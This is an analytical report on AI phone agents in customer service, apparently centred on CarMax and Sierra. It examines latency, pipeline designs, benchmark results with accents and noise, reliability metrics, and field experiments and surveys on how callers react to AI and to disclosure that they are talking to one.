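According to Sierra's guide, that employee needs to know who is calling, what she wants, what the agent has collected, what it tried, what happened and why it is transferring the call. Cisco, which sells call-center software, gives its users a similar summary with the context and the reasons for the call and the transfer. The summary of Meyer's call might read: "Kristin Meyer. Test drive of blue 2023 CR-V saved for Saturday, 10:00. Wants to sell her current car and asks whether an engine warning light will lower the offer."

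If the booking had failed, a summary based only on the conversation could still list it as saved, and the associate would repeat the error with more authority. The booking status in the summary should come from the booking system. Sierra also warns that the call center's own equipment may drop the summary during the transfer.

Companies can rehearse such calls before any customer makes one. Sierra simulates callers with a goal, a mood and a level of patience, and adds background noise to their voices. It then uses another AI model to judge whether the agent succeeded. The company can replay the same call to check whether a change fixed a problem.

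### Where the seconds go

*Latency* is the delay between the end of the caller's speech and the start of the agent's reply. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), a paper on AI phone calls in health care, describes how developers choose a total delay that feels natural and divide it among judging that the caller has finished, completing the transcript, getting the model's first words, producing the first sound and playing it. Any lookup has to fit in the same total.

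The table gives a rough time budget for answering Meyer's question about the CR-V. The figures come from the Salesforce chain and the slower of the two chains in the Spanish test, which uses free software called LiveKit.

| Stage | Seconds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Judging that the caller has finished | 0.58 | Popoca Moran and colleagues |
| Completing the transcript (0.24 seconds, during the stage above) | 0 | Popoca Moran and colleagues |
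| First words from the language model | 0.68 | Popoca Moran and colleagues |
| Rest of the first sentence | 0.14 | Qiu and colleagues |
| First sound from the synthesizer | 0.22 | Qiu and colleagues |
| Carrying the sound both ways over the internet | 0.64 | Popoca Moran and colleagues |
| **Reply without a lookup** | **2.26** | |
| One tool call | 1.12 | Popoca Moran and colleagues |
| **Reply with a lookup** | **3.38** | |

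These totals are rough because they add figures from two systems, but they are close to the medians for the whole LiveKit chain, which were 2.1 seconds without a tool call and 3.2 seconds with one. A real phone line would probably add a little delay. In the Spanish test, one reply in twenty took more than 4.5 seconds on each of the three systems.

Developers' figures tend to be lower because they start timing later or stop sooner. OpenAI gives 0.8 seconds for GPT-Live, but the listener in the Spanish test waited a median of 2.4 seconds. Most of the difference was the time the sound took to travel to OpenAI's service and back. Qiu and colleagues report 0.755 seconds for their chain, which is the sum of three stages that begin once the transcript is ready. Their system first waits for 0.7 seconds of silence, so a caller would hear the reply after about 1.5 seconds, plus any delay on the line.

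Overlapping the stages saves the most time. Qiu and colleagues estimate that a chain takes about 1.6 seconds if each stage finishes before the next starts, but 0.9 seconds if each stage passes on its work piece by piece. Sierra also runs independent tasks in parallel and sends the same request to several model suppliers, using the first valid answer.

When a lookup still takes too long, the agent can fill the gap with a phrase such as "let me check that for you", so Meyer at least knows it heard her. Sierra uses such phrases but does not count them as the reply when it measures latency. Sierra gives no overall latency figure for its agents in that article.

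### A single model instead of a chain

Converting speech to text loses how the caller said it. Meyer's "okay" is transcribed the same way whether she is agreeing or just listening. A single model works directly from the sound, which may be why GPT-Live never mistook an "ok" for agreement to a deal. OpenAI similarly argues for its design by saying that chains of models add delay and ignore tone and pacing.

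Single models are not always much faster than chains. In *Conversation Coach* (2026), a system for practicing difficult conversations at work, Amazon's single model started its reply after a median of 1.4 seconds, compared with 4.2 seconds for a chain. In the Spanish test, GPT-Live beat the faster chain by only 0.17 seconds, which could be due to chance. The choice of components probably explains much of the difference between the two results. The chain in *Conversation Coach* used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a fairly large language model, while the Spanish chains used GPT-4.1 mini, which is small and fast.

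But the slow chain was better at following instructions and staying in its role, although this could be due to the language model rather than the design. Both abilities would matter to a car store, because its agent has to follow rules on what it may promise.

Chains are also easier to inspect than a single model. If Meyer arrives on Saturday and finds the wrong car, the 2021 CR-V, waiting for her, the store can read the transcript, the search and the booking request to find the step that went wrong. With a single model, the error may lie somewhere between the sound and the request, where there is no text to examine.

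Sierra prefers the chain for most business work, citing reliability, capability and visibility. Its engineers joke that you can't "make an API call to a system of record with voice tokens", meaning that a company's databases accept structured text, not sound. The preference may have weakened since the article appeared in a series for the first anniversary of the voice product, which launched in October 2024 according to Sierra's *Voice turns one*. By May 2026, single models had become much better at customer service tasks, according to *𝜏-voice*, a Sierra post about the same simulated calls. Sierra had not yet published a direct comparison with chains.

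GPT-Live, as Popoca Moran and colleagues set it up, combines the two designs. One model listens and talks. When it needs a tool, it passes the job to a separate text model and can keep talking while it waits. On a call like Meyer's, the first model would handle the pauses and the murmured "okay", and the second would search the stock and write the booking as text that the store could check.

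## How AI voice agents perform in controlled tests

The best AI voice agents now complete about four-fifths of the tasks in the leading simulation of customer service calls, up from less than a third in August 2025. Scores are much lower in tests where the caller makes several requests, has a television on, or gives a name that the agent must record exactly. Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of CarMax's agents.

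### A customer played by software

Most of these tests follow the design of *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, June 2024), a paper by researchers at Sierra. One AI model plays a customer, another plays the company's agent, and the two exchange written messages. The customer has a goal, and the agent has a written company policy and tools for reading and changing an invented company's records. The database for the retail tasks holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, according to *CAST* (2026), a paper about training such agents.

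In one retail task, the customer wants to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct an address. The agent has to find the order, check that the policy allows the exchange, and make both changes. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the correct final state. An agent that exchanges the puzzle but leaves the old address fails the whole task, even if the customer sounded satisfied.

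This check works well for bookings and refunds. It is less useful for questions that don't change any records, such as what time a store closes, because the database is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Some tasks therefore also check what the agent told the customer.

According to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known problems, such as incorrect answer keys or contradictory policies, so an agent could act correctly and still fail. Sierra included corrections from outside users in its March 2026 release.

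In 2024, GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, completed fewer than half of the tasks. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added tasks set at a phone company, where customers also have to take some of the steps themselves, as on a technical support call.

### From writing to speech

The voice version came out in March 2026. Ray and colleagues took 278 of the written tasks (114 retail, 50 airline and 114 telecom) and had the simulated customer speak. They tested three models that work directly from sound, which OpenAI, Google and xAI had released between December 2025 and February 2026.

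OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks when it communicated in writing. On a clean line with an American-accented caller, xAI's voice model completed 51%, OpenAI's 49% and Google's 31%. With noise, varied accents and interruptions, xAI's score fell to 38%, OpenAI's to 35% and Google's to 26%.

Speech itself may explain only part of the gap between 85% and 51%. GPT-5 reasons before it answers. GPT-4.1, which doesn't, completed 54% in writing, barely more than the best voice model on a clean line. The top voice score rose to 67% in April 2026, when xAI released a voice model that reasons, according to Sierra's post on the test.

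Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, ran the same xAI model on the same 278 tasks and reported a score of only 52.1% in June. The 15-point difference is too large to be due to chance, so it probably comes from how each tester ran the simulated calls. One tester's score is therefore a poor guide to another's result.

By early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* ranked Phonic 1.1 first with 82.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Live scored 75.0%, OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 scored 74.5% with its stronger backend model, and Grok Voice 3.0 scored 71.6%. These scores appear to be from the original version of the test, because GPT-Realtime-2 is still listed with its June score of 39.8%. Phonic's score is close to the 85% that GPT-5 scored in text, but text models have also improved since GPT-5.

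The newest version, τ-Voice 2.0, has 50 tasks in each of the three areas and uses a newer model, GPT-5.5, as the caller. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* states that scores from τ-Voice 2.0 are not comparable with those from the original. The caller has one of two voices, down from seven, so the new version may show less about how well agents handle accents.

### Noise, accents and interruptions

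Ray and colleagues added the difficulties to the retail tasks one at a time to find out which lowered performance the most. The table shows the percentage of tasks each company's model completed, as reported in the March 2026 paper. "Interruptions" also includes coughs, murmurs of "mm-hmm" and remarks to someone else in the room.

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
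| Clean line | 45% | 71% | 48% | 55% |
| Noise only | 40% | 67% | 46% | 51% |
| Accents only | 44% | 60% | 30% | 44% |
| Interruptions only | 33% | 57% | 52% | 47% |
| All three | 30% | 45% | 39% | 38% |

Accents lowered performance the most on average, but they hardly affected Google's model, while they reduced the number of tasks xAI's model completed by more than a third. A company that chose a model by its score on clean audio could end up with one that works badly for some of its customers. However, the accents were synthetic, and with 114 tasks a difference of 4 or 5 points may be due to chance. Chance probably explains why xAI's model did slightly better with interruptions than without.

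These were all single models, whereas Sierra prefers chains. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), published in May by employees of ServiceNow, a business-software company, tested both designs in 213 scenarios about flights, hospital personnel matters and office computing. A French accent lowered the chains' task completion by an average of 10 points, as did café noise, and the two together lowered it by 19. The single models lost no more than 5 points on average, even with both.

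If CarMax's agents run on a chain, this result is a reason to test them with accented callers. They wouldn't necessarily lose 19 points, because the seven chains differed widely and Sierra combines several speech recognizers.

*VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100 calls to an energy company about bills and help with payments. With a television in the background, the completion rate across the systems tested fell from 38.7% to 8.6%. The noise in Ray and colleagues' test, which included traffic and barking dogs, caused a drop of only about 4 points. A television produces steady speech, which an agent may mistake for the caller's.

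The best of the 14 systems in that September study completed 44.7% of the calls, and the worst completed 17.3%. One likely reason for the low completion rates is that each caller made two to four requests. An agent that got each request right 75% of the time would complete only 42% of calls with three requests, such as the one from Kristin Meyer, the invented caller who asked about the CR-V.

### Succeeding every time

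Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced *pass^k*, the chance that an agent completes the same task in all of *k* separate tries, because an average success rate doesn't show whether an agent always fails the same tasks or occasionally fails all of them.

To estimate it, a tester runs the task *n* times and counts the successes, *c*. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* tries that contain only successes:

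pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The tester then averages the result over all the tasks.

Suppose an agent books a test drive correctly in 6 of 8 tries, a success rate of 75%. The eight tries form 28 different pairs, and both tries succeeded in 15 of them, so pass^2 is 15/28, or about 54%. For groups of four, pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%, and for all eight, pass^8 is zero.

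Squaring the 75% would be simpler and gives 56%. Bogavelli and colleagues use this kind of shortcut, raising each scenario's success rate to the power *k*. The result tends to be slightly too high when the success rate comes from only a few tries.

For a company that takes thousands of similar calls, pass^k helps show whether an agent fails unpredictably or consistently on certain requests. Two agents could each complete 75% of 1,000 calls, spread evenly over four kinds of request. The first might fail a quarter of the time on every kind, while the second always succeeds on three kinds and always fails on the fourth, such as transferring a car from another state. Both would fail on 250 calls, but pass^8 would be about 10% for the first agent and 75% for the second.

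The company can avoid the predictable agent's failures by sending every transfer request to an associate. It can't do the same for the erratic agent, whose failures aren't limited to one kind of call. A manager who tests the erratic agent once on each of the four kinds of call may also see it succeed every time and conclude that it works.

Even an agent that handles a request correctly 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting 100 such calls right in a row. Over 10,000 calls, it would mishandle about 100.

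GPT-4o's chance of passing the same retail task eight times in a row (pass^8) was below 25% in 2024. In ServiceNow's May 2026 test, a chain built around GPT-5.4 had the highest average accuracy, passing 50% of its tries, but its estimated chance of passing five in a row was 22%. GPT-Realtime-1.5, a single model, passed 47% of its tries and had an estimated 28% chance of passing five in a row. Both differences between the two systems are within the margin of error.

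If the chain had had a 50% chance of passing each scenario, its chance of five passes in a row would have been about 3%. The actual figure was 22%, so the chain was reliable on some scenarios and unreliable on others. A company that ran this test on its own calls could find the scenarios its agent handles unreliably and give those calls to employees.

### Taking down a name

To book an appointment, an agent has to collect details that it can't look up. *τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, September 2026) tests this step on its own with 200 tasks in which an agent has to collect a name, date, code or similar item. Artificial Analysis runs what seems to be the same test, in which the agent calls back a customer of a clinic, hotel or auto service business to get one missing detail.

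A text-based agent recorded all 200 items correctly. Four voice systems recorded between 14% and 41% correctly, but an item counted only if the system got it right under three different sound conditions. The best system's accuracy on single calls would be about 74% if its errors were independent, and closer to 41% if it failed on the same items every time.

When the agents had a detail wrong and tried to verify it with the caller, they corrected only 24% to 37% of the errors. Their scores rose by 14 to 31 points when they followed a fixed procedure of asking for the spelling, reading it back, correcting it and getting a confirmation. The procedure added 21 to 28 seconds to each call, which is reasonable when a customer will travel across town for a test drive.

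### Speech recognition and accents

Synthetic accents are only a rough substitute for real ones. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used recordings of real people to test 16 speech recognition systems released between 2021 and 2025. They measured word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. For each of eight sets of recordings, they compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate.

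The average gap ranged from 9 points, between southern British and Irish speakers, to 26 points, between mainstream American speakers and Vietnamese speakers of English reading from *The Little Prince*. The gap narrowed reliably over the years in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those it widened again with the latest systems.

Newer systems were sometimes far worse for some groups. On one list of sentences, the error rate for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, rose by 65 points from one system to the next. Metzger and colleagues blame developers' standard tests, which always include mainstream American English but often leave out other accents. A developer can therefore make a system worse for some speakers without noticing.

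These gaps are large partly because the researchers picked the worst accent in each set, and the averages include systems from 2021. A current phone agent may do better, but because progress was uneven, a company that changes its recognizer should test it again on a range of accents.

Speech recognition accuracy also differs among people who grew up in the same part of the United States. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) compared systems from Apple, Amazon, Google and IBM on speakers from the Pacific Northwest. The average word error rate was 15% for white speakers, 20% for African Americans, 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23% for Mexican Americans.

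The choice of system mattered even more than the speaker's group. Amazon's system had error rates of 7% to 13%, so every group had a lower error rate with it than white speakers had with any of the other three. But Amazon's system still made nearly twice as many errors for Mexican Americans as for white speakers. A gap like this might not show up in an overall resolution rate, such as the one CarMax says has improved, because most callers could do well while a minority had to repeat themselves.

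### Tests with human callers

*Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (Artificial Analysis, August 24, 2026) describes a test that uses people instead of simulated customers. Paid participants have the same assigned conversation with two agents, without knowing which is which, and choose the one they prefer. In 15 of the 35 scenarios, the agent has to take an action. In one, the caller wants a dental check-up on Tuesday at 9:30, or on the earliest free morning if that slot is taken.

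The agents did well on these tasks, which are much closer to booking a test drive than a disputed airline refund is. The best agent completed 94.7% of them in August. In early December, the highest completion rate was 94.8%, achieved by Grok Voice 3.0, which SpaceXSI announced on October 14 in *Introducing Grok Voice 3.0* (2026).

The same voice agent can score very differently on different tests. In December, Gemini 3.8 Live had completed 94.6% of the tasks with human callers but only 30.1% of the simulated customer service tasks. The human callers had simpler requests, which probably explains most of the difference. Artificial Analysis also excludes calls in which the participant strays from the assigned task, as real customers may do.

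In August, participants liked a version of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live best, though it completed only 74.6% of its tasks and was not the most reliable agent. Artificial Analysis found that people tended to prefer agents that replied quickly and sounded natural, and that some conversations sounded successful even though the final action had failed.

### How much the tests reveal about CarMax

CarMax's supplier, Sierra, wrote the best-known test of such agents, and its employees worked on the later versions, including *τ-Multilingual* (2026). Sierra has a commercial interest in the tests looking hard, because companies have a reason to pay for its checks and procedures if an AI model without them fails half of its calls. Sierra also chooses the tasks and can build its products with them in mind.

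However, the published scores are for other companies' models, and many reflect poorly on voice agents in general. Sierra has also released the code, so Artificial Analysis could run the test itself, and it got a lower score. Sierra does not appear to have published a score for the agents it sells.

The simulated callers are a bigger weakness. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated caller is more patient than a real customer and has a perfect memory. It also reads the agent's words instead of listening to them, so it can't mishear a price. Real callers may hang up or demand a person, which could make the results worse than in the simulation, but they may also notice a mistake that a simulated caller would let pass. In Meyer and colleagues' test, the simulated caller often accepted a wrong result because it heard the agent's assurance but couldn't see the records.

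Simulated callers also make mistakes. Bogavelli and colleagues had to rerun 12% of the calls in a sample of four systems, almost always because the caller had strayed from its instructions. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using recordings of real people, including their hesitations, but recordings can't respond to the agent's questions, such as which car the caller means.

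The tasks also differ from CarMax's calls. CarMax's agents mostly answer short questions and pass harder ones to associates, so a score of 38% on airline, retail and telecom tasks doesn't mean that they fail 62% of callers. The tests are more relevant to the bookings that CarMax is adding, where the agent has to change a record. None of the tests checks whether an agent says a sold car is still available, or sends a trade-in question to the repair desk.

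CarMax could test these things itself. OpenAI's *Voice agent evaluation*, a guide for developers, recommends starting with single requests in a synthetic voice, then replaying saved recordings, then running whole conversations with a simulated caller. CarMax could mark a car as sold in a copy of its stock records, have callers with different accents ask for it 100 times each, and count how often the agent offers them a test drive for that car.

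## Field experiments and surveys on how callers respond to AI

In surveys, between a tenth and a third of people say they would hang up on an AI voice agent. People on real calls have often been more tolerant. In one experiment, borrowers were no more likely to hang up in the first ten seconds on an AI than on a person, and nearly four in five job applicants given the choice picked an AI interviewer. But no published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people who phone a store to either a modern AI voice agent or an employee, so the evidence comes from other kinds of calls.

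### A phone company that replaced its menu

The closest match to CarMax is a large telecommunications company that replaced its call center's phone menu with a voice-based AI system. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Voice-Based AI in Customer Service*, studied the change as a natural experiment, in which the company's rollout, rather than random assignment by researchers, created the comparison.

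At first, callers spent longer with the AI and asked for a person more often. Both effects faded, while complaints fell and stayed down. Complaints fell for simple requests whether or not the caller had used the AI before, but for complex requests, callers seemed to need some experience with it before complaints fell. A phone company's customers can get that experience over a year or two of calls about bills and faults. Most people buy a car only every few years, so CarMax's callers may never get it.

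Callers asked for a person more often and complained more when the AI misheard them. CarMax's overall complaints could therefore fall while complaints rise among callers whose accents the software transcribes badly.

The result may not fully apply to CarMax, because the phone company's system replaced a menu, while some of CarMax's callers used to reach a service operator or a consultant. For them, an AI that asks questions first could feel like worse service. Complaints are also a weak measure for a store, because an annoyed car shopper can call another dealer, while a phone customer with a contract has a reason to complain. The phone company's system was also older than the language models behind today's agents, which should handle complex requests better.

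*Does Voice-based AI Improve Call Center Operational Performance?* (Li and Liu, 2021) examines a similar change at a telecommunications company, perhaps the same one, since Luning Liu worked on both papers. Calls got longer on average, but the number of calls per day did not change significantly. This may mean that the AI left few problems unsolved, since people with unsolved problems should have called back and raised the number. But the number could also have stayed level because some customers called back while others gave up on the phone line.

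### Trials with newer systems

Evidence on current voice agents is weaker. In March 2026, a neurology practice in Boca Raton, Florida, began sending all its inbound calls to an AI system, much as CarMax does. The system answers simple questions, takes down the caller's details and passes on anything that needs a person. Callers can ask for a person at any time. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Call Center Operations in a High-Volume Neurology Practice* (Espinosa, Espinosa and Espinosa, 2026) compares the 90 days before the change with the 86 days after it. The backlog of unresolved messages fell from more than 500 to fewer than 10, and the share of requests the practice settled the same day rose from under 50% to over 90%.

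The practice evaluated itself and had no control group, so other changes that spring could have contributed to the results. The figures are also hard to reconcile. The practice says it gets 400 to 500 calls a day, which would be at least 34,000 in 86 days, or about 24,000 if it counted only weekdays, but the AI system logged 5,484 calls and message threads. The study suggests that an AI can clear a queue where callers had trouble getting through, but it is weak evidence about callers who would otherwise have reached a person quickly.

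A German trial involves a task closer to the booking function that CarMax is adding. Grabe and Lübke (2025), in *Justification for AI Use*, registered an experiment in which an agent built on a language model phones customers of a large technology company to arrange appointments. Of a planned 8,000 customers, half would hear the agent give its name and the purpose of the call, and the other half would also hear why an AI was calling, for example because it could offer an earlier appointment. The main outcome is whether the customer books.

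Grabe and Lübke do not appear to have published results yet. Because both groups talk to the AI, the trial can show whether an explanation helps, but not whether a human caller would have booked more appointments. According to the registration, the company also puts everyone it calls on a given day into the same group. The trial was due to run for less than four weeks, so it may effectively compare only about two dozen days, and a few unusual days could produce a difference between the groups.

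The best recent experimental design for a retailer comes from written chat. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) randomly assigned visitors on 100 websites to different chat conditions between May and September 2026. On the 20 sites that already had employees answering chats, 30% of visitors got an employee, 30% got a sales agent called Javo, 30% got a general-purpose AI model and 10% got no chat. One of the main outcomes was revenue per visitor, which matters more to a store than how many people finish a conversation. A car retailer could split its phone calls the same way. The chat results wouldn't be enough to predict how its callers would respond, because callers may also have to wait through silences or repeat misheard names.

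### Telling people that they are talking to a machine

For years, the best-known finding about AI on the phone was that it sells well unless customers are first told it is AI. The finding comes from *Machines vs. Humans*, a 2019 study by Xueming Luo and colleagues, in which AI and human callers offered borrowers an attractive loan renewal. According to *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the AI did as well as proficient human callers, but its success rate fell by 80% when the call began with the disclosure. Customers who heard the disclosure first also rated the AI as less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

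That result is now mainly of historical interest. It comes from unsolicited sales calls to borrowers, whereas people who call a store have already decided that the call is worth making. People in 2019 also had little reason to expect a machine on the phone to be useful.

A later experiment, reported in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, found a smaller effect. Xu, Dai and Yan worked with a Chinese platform that matches truck drivers with loads. The platform randomly assigned 11,000 drivers to receive one of six versions of a call from its voice chatbot. In the plain version, the chatbot introduced itself as the dispatcher and asked whether the driver could take a certain load. Other versions added a statement that it was an AI, or made it sound more human with interjections such as "well" and fillers such as "um".

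The table's estimates come from Xu, Dai and Yan's *Online Appendix* and are percentage-point differences from the plain call. "Response" is the share of drivers who responded to the chatbot, and "interest" is the share who showed an intention to accept the load.

| Version of the call | Response | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | −11.1 | +0.8 (could be chance) |
| Interjections only | +5.6 | +10.1 |
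| Fillers only | +7.3 | +19.7 |
| Interjections and fillers | +7.3 | +13.3 |
| Interjections, fillers and disclosure | +1.8 (could be chance) | +15.0 |

Disclosure alone made drivers less likely to respond, but it did not measurably reduce the share who were interested in the load. This may be because most of the drivers who hung up didn't want the load anyway. If the same is true of car shoppers, a store that counts only hang-ups would overestimate how much business it loses because of disclosure.

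Human-like interjections and fillers partly offset the negative effect of disclosure. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Making voice chatbots more effective by design*, an article from Yuqian Xu's business school, describes their benefit as similar with or without disclosure. The figures for interest fit that description, but among drivers who heard both interjections and fillers, disclosure still lowered the response rate by about 5.5 percentage points.

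These calls resemble CarMax's in that the chatbot handled the basics before a person took over. When a driver asked about the price, it replied that someone would discuss it later. The calls otherwise differ greatly from CarMax's, since the drivers received them unprompted and the chatbot was an older system. The platform had already adopted the human touches by December 2022. An "um" may help a stiff voice more than a current one, which already sounds fairly natural.

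Imitating other human habits can make customers less satisfied. In *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (2026), 386 people read a dialogue between a customer and an AI that either made small talk or didn't. Average satisfaction was 5.79 without the small talk and 4.91 with it, a fairly large difference. The participants only read a script, but the result makes sense for calls to a store, because small talk delays the answer the customer called to get, while an "um" takes a fraction of a second.

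*The AI Voice Assortment Problem* (Jia, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on persuasion by voice chatbots. Gentle and stern tones worked better than a flirtatious one, while the voice's apparent age made no overall difference. Effects also varied with the customer's gender and the product's price, so a voice that works well for selling cheap goods may be wrong for a $27,000 car.

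### Job applicants who chose the AI

The experiment most favorable to AI voice agents was in hiring. For *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment firm that randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The jobs were entry-level customer service positions in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). Human recruiters evaluated every interview and decided whom to hire.

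Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers than those interviewed by a human. They were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to still be in it after 30 days. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in hiring, notes that the main comparison covers 53,660 of the 67,056 applications that the firm randomized. Most of the others presumably belonged to applicants who could choose between the AI and a human interviewer.

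The AI's advantage was in collecting information. In their 2026 revision, Jabarian and Henkel analyze the transcripts and find that the AI interviewed applicants more consistently while still adapting to their answers, and that this consistency was associated with more information useful for hiring. CarMax's agents have a similar job when they question callers before a transfer. An agent that always asks may do this better than a busy employee who sometimes forgets.

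But collecting more information can create work for whoever reads it. Recruiters took about twice as long to review the notes from AI interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. A CarMax associate with a customer on the line has less time to read than a recruiter, so a long summary would be little better than no summary.

Nearly four in five applicants who could choose between an AI and a recruiter chose the AI. eWeek mentions convenience as a possible reason, and the AI let them book an interview sooner. About 7% of the AI interviews had technical problems, and applicants found the AI much less natural than a recruiter. They still rated the interview itself about the same, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025).

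Car shoppers can't be expected to choose an AI as often as job applicants, four in five of whom did. An applicant who dislikes the interviewer may carry on because hanging up could mean losing the job, while a shopper loses very little by trying another dealer. But shoppers, like applicants, will probably accept a less natural conversation if it gets them what they want sooner.

### Borrowers who paid the AI less

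Choi and colleagues found the opposite in a harder task. They studied calls by a Chinese online lender to borrowers who had missed a payment. Each month, the lender set aside a random 10% of the larger overdue debts. When the borrower was late for the second time, it randomly assigned half of these debts to human callers from the start. AI callers handled the other half until people took over on the sixth day.

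By day 5, the AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount. The gap shrank to 2 points by day 10, after people had taken over, and to 0.8 points by day 30. It barely changed over the next 11 months. Borrowers the AI had called first were also 1 to 2 points more likely to be late with each of the next 12 monthly payments. By comparison, the effect of a first call from an inexperienced employee wore off within days.

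On the first calls, borrowers were no more likely to hang up within ten seconds on the AI than on a human caller, even though its synthetic voice was easy to recognize as not human. The AI's conversations were 31 seconds shorter on average, and borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay. Those who did promise were less likely to pay. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less obliged to keep a promise to a machine.

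A test drive booking is also a kind of promise. If people feel less bound by an appointment they made with an AI, CarMax could get more bookings but also more no-shows. The effect would probably be weaker than with debt repayment, because the customer wants the test drive. CarMax could test this by comparing attendance for appointments made with the AI, with associates and on the website.

The study tested an old system, using data from cases that began between April 2021 and November 2022. The system followed a script and sorted the borrower's replies into seven categories. An agent built on a current language model could hold a longer and more useful conversation, but that may not help much if the trouble is that borrowers feel less bound by promises to a machine.

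The lender upgraded its AI five times. After the most successful upgrade, the AI collected 3 points more in the first five days, but the people who took over on day 6 collected 3 points less. The better AI had mostly reached the easier borrowers first. The same thing could happen at CarMax. As its AI agents improve, associates will get a harder mix of calls, and their results may look worse even though they are doing nothing wrong.

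People may also prefer a machine when the subject is embarrassing. Help Net Security's *Consumers feel less judged by AI debt collectors* describes a study in 11 European countries that used scripted calls from either a person or an AI voice assistant. Participants felt less judged by the AI. This could help explain why the Chinese borrowers paid less when an AI called, if shame was part of their reason for paying. It could also be an advantage for CarMax, because a caller with a recent bankruptcy might find it easier to ask an AI whether a loan is possible, even if an associate has to give the answer.

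### What callers say in surveys

Most recent surveys come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Answering services, which employ people to take calls for other businesses, report that the public dislikes AI, while companies that sell AI for phone calls emphasize how many people will accept it.

*Bot-Fatigue Harms Businesses* (2026), from the answering service AnswerConnect, reports that about one in three of 6,000 people surveyed said they would hang up on AI. *59% of Consumers Will Trust an AI Voice Agent*, from the AI vendor Oriserve, reports on a survey of 1,000 North American consumers by the research firm Metrigy in early 2026. In that survey, 59% said they would give the AI time to solve their problem if they knew they could reach a person, 30% would ask for a person at once, and 11% would hang up. An AI vendor could present these results as majority support, while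 an answering service could combine the last two groups and report that 41% of callers refuse to deal with AI.

There is less evidence about car shoppers in particular. Invoca's *AI in Customer Experience* (2026) describes a survey of 700 US consumers who had recently made a major purchase in industries that included cars, insurance, health care and telecommunications. Invoca sells software for handling such customers' calls. According to CustomerZone360, 83% of consumers in Invoca's data want an AI to identify itself. Insurance buyers may have different questions from used-car buyers, so the overall figure is only a rough guide to CarMax's customers.

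People want to know when they are talking to an AI, but many dislike being told. In Answering Service Care's *Robots Reveal Yourself*, 55% of consumers reacted negatively to an AI that identified itself. Both can be true because a caller may want to know in order to ask for a person. Answering Service Care gives two different figures for how many would hang up. *Robots Reveal Yourself* gives 22% of those who reacted negatively, which would be 12% of all respondents, while an Answering Service Care article for a franchise association gives 22% of Americans.

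The article also offers some evidence from the company's analysis of more than a million real calls. Callers abandoned 4% of those answered by people, and disclosed AI "can spike that number to nearly 25%". *Why AI Disclosure Could Make or Break Customer Trust* (Willing, 2025) presents the 25% as an average, although "can spike" sounds more like a maximum. The calls were not assigned to AI or people at random, so the businesses that used AI may have had different callers or used it at busier times. The 25% may also include callers who hung up satisfied after the AI answered their question.

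The next table sets what people say about hanging up beside what they did on real calls.

| Source | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AnswerConnect | Survey | About 33% would hang up |
| Answering Service Care | Survey | 12% or 22% would hang up, depending on the reading |
| Oriserve, on Metrigy's survey | Survey | 11% would hang up |
| Answering Service Care | Call records, no random assignment | Up to 21 points more abandoned calls |
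| Xu, Dai and Yan | Randomized calls to truck drivers | 11 points fewer responses after disclosure |
| Choi and colleagues | Randomized calls to borrowers | No more hang-ups in the first ten seconds |

The survey results differ from each other by a factor of three, about as large as the gap between the surveys and the experiments, so no single survey can predict what CarMax's callers will do. The highest figure is also hard to reconcile with CarMax's claim that its unresolved rate fell after launch. If a third of callers hung up as soon as they heard an AI, at least a third of calls would probably go unresolved, and an even larger share would have had to go unresolved under the old system.

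### Why the surveys and experiments disagree

People can say in a survey that they would wait for a human without having to do it. Answering Service Care's *Should This Call Be AI or Human?*, based on 2,003 US consumers in July 2026, reports that Gen Z, the youngest adults, would wait 17 minutes for a human. Few people calling from a parking lot to ask whether a store is still open would wait that long. Survey questions also tend to leave out the wait, so people asked whether they prefer a person or an AI probably imagine a person who picks up immediately. Real callers often have to choose between an AI now and a person later, and the job applicants who faced roughly that choice mostly took the AI.

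In the same survey, preferences varied with the type of call and the caller. For a 911 call, only 54% of people in the Northeast and 64% in the Midwest said they wanted a human. The rest preferred AI or had no preference. Those shares are surprisingly low for calls where a mistake could kill someone, which suggests that some respondents gave the questions little thought. Most of the other differences were between age groups, so a store's results could depend on how old its customers are.

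Who placed the call also matters. The truck drivers and borrowers were answering calls they had not asked for, and borrowers in arrears have good reason to avoid talking. CarMax's customers call because they want something, which should make them more patient with an AI than the drivers were. But unlike the borrowers, who still owed the lender money, they can call a competitor if the AI doesn't help them.

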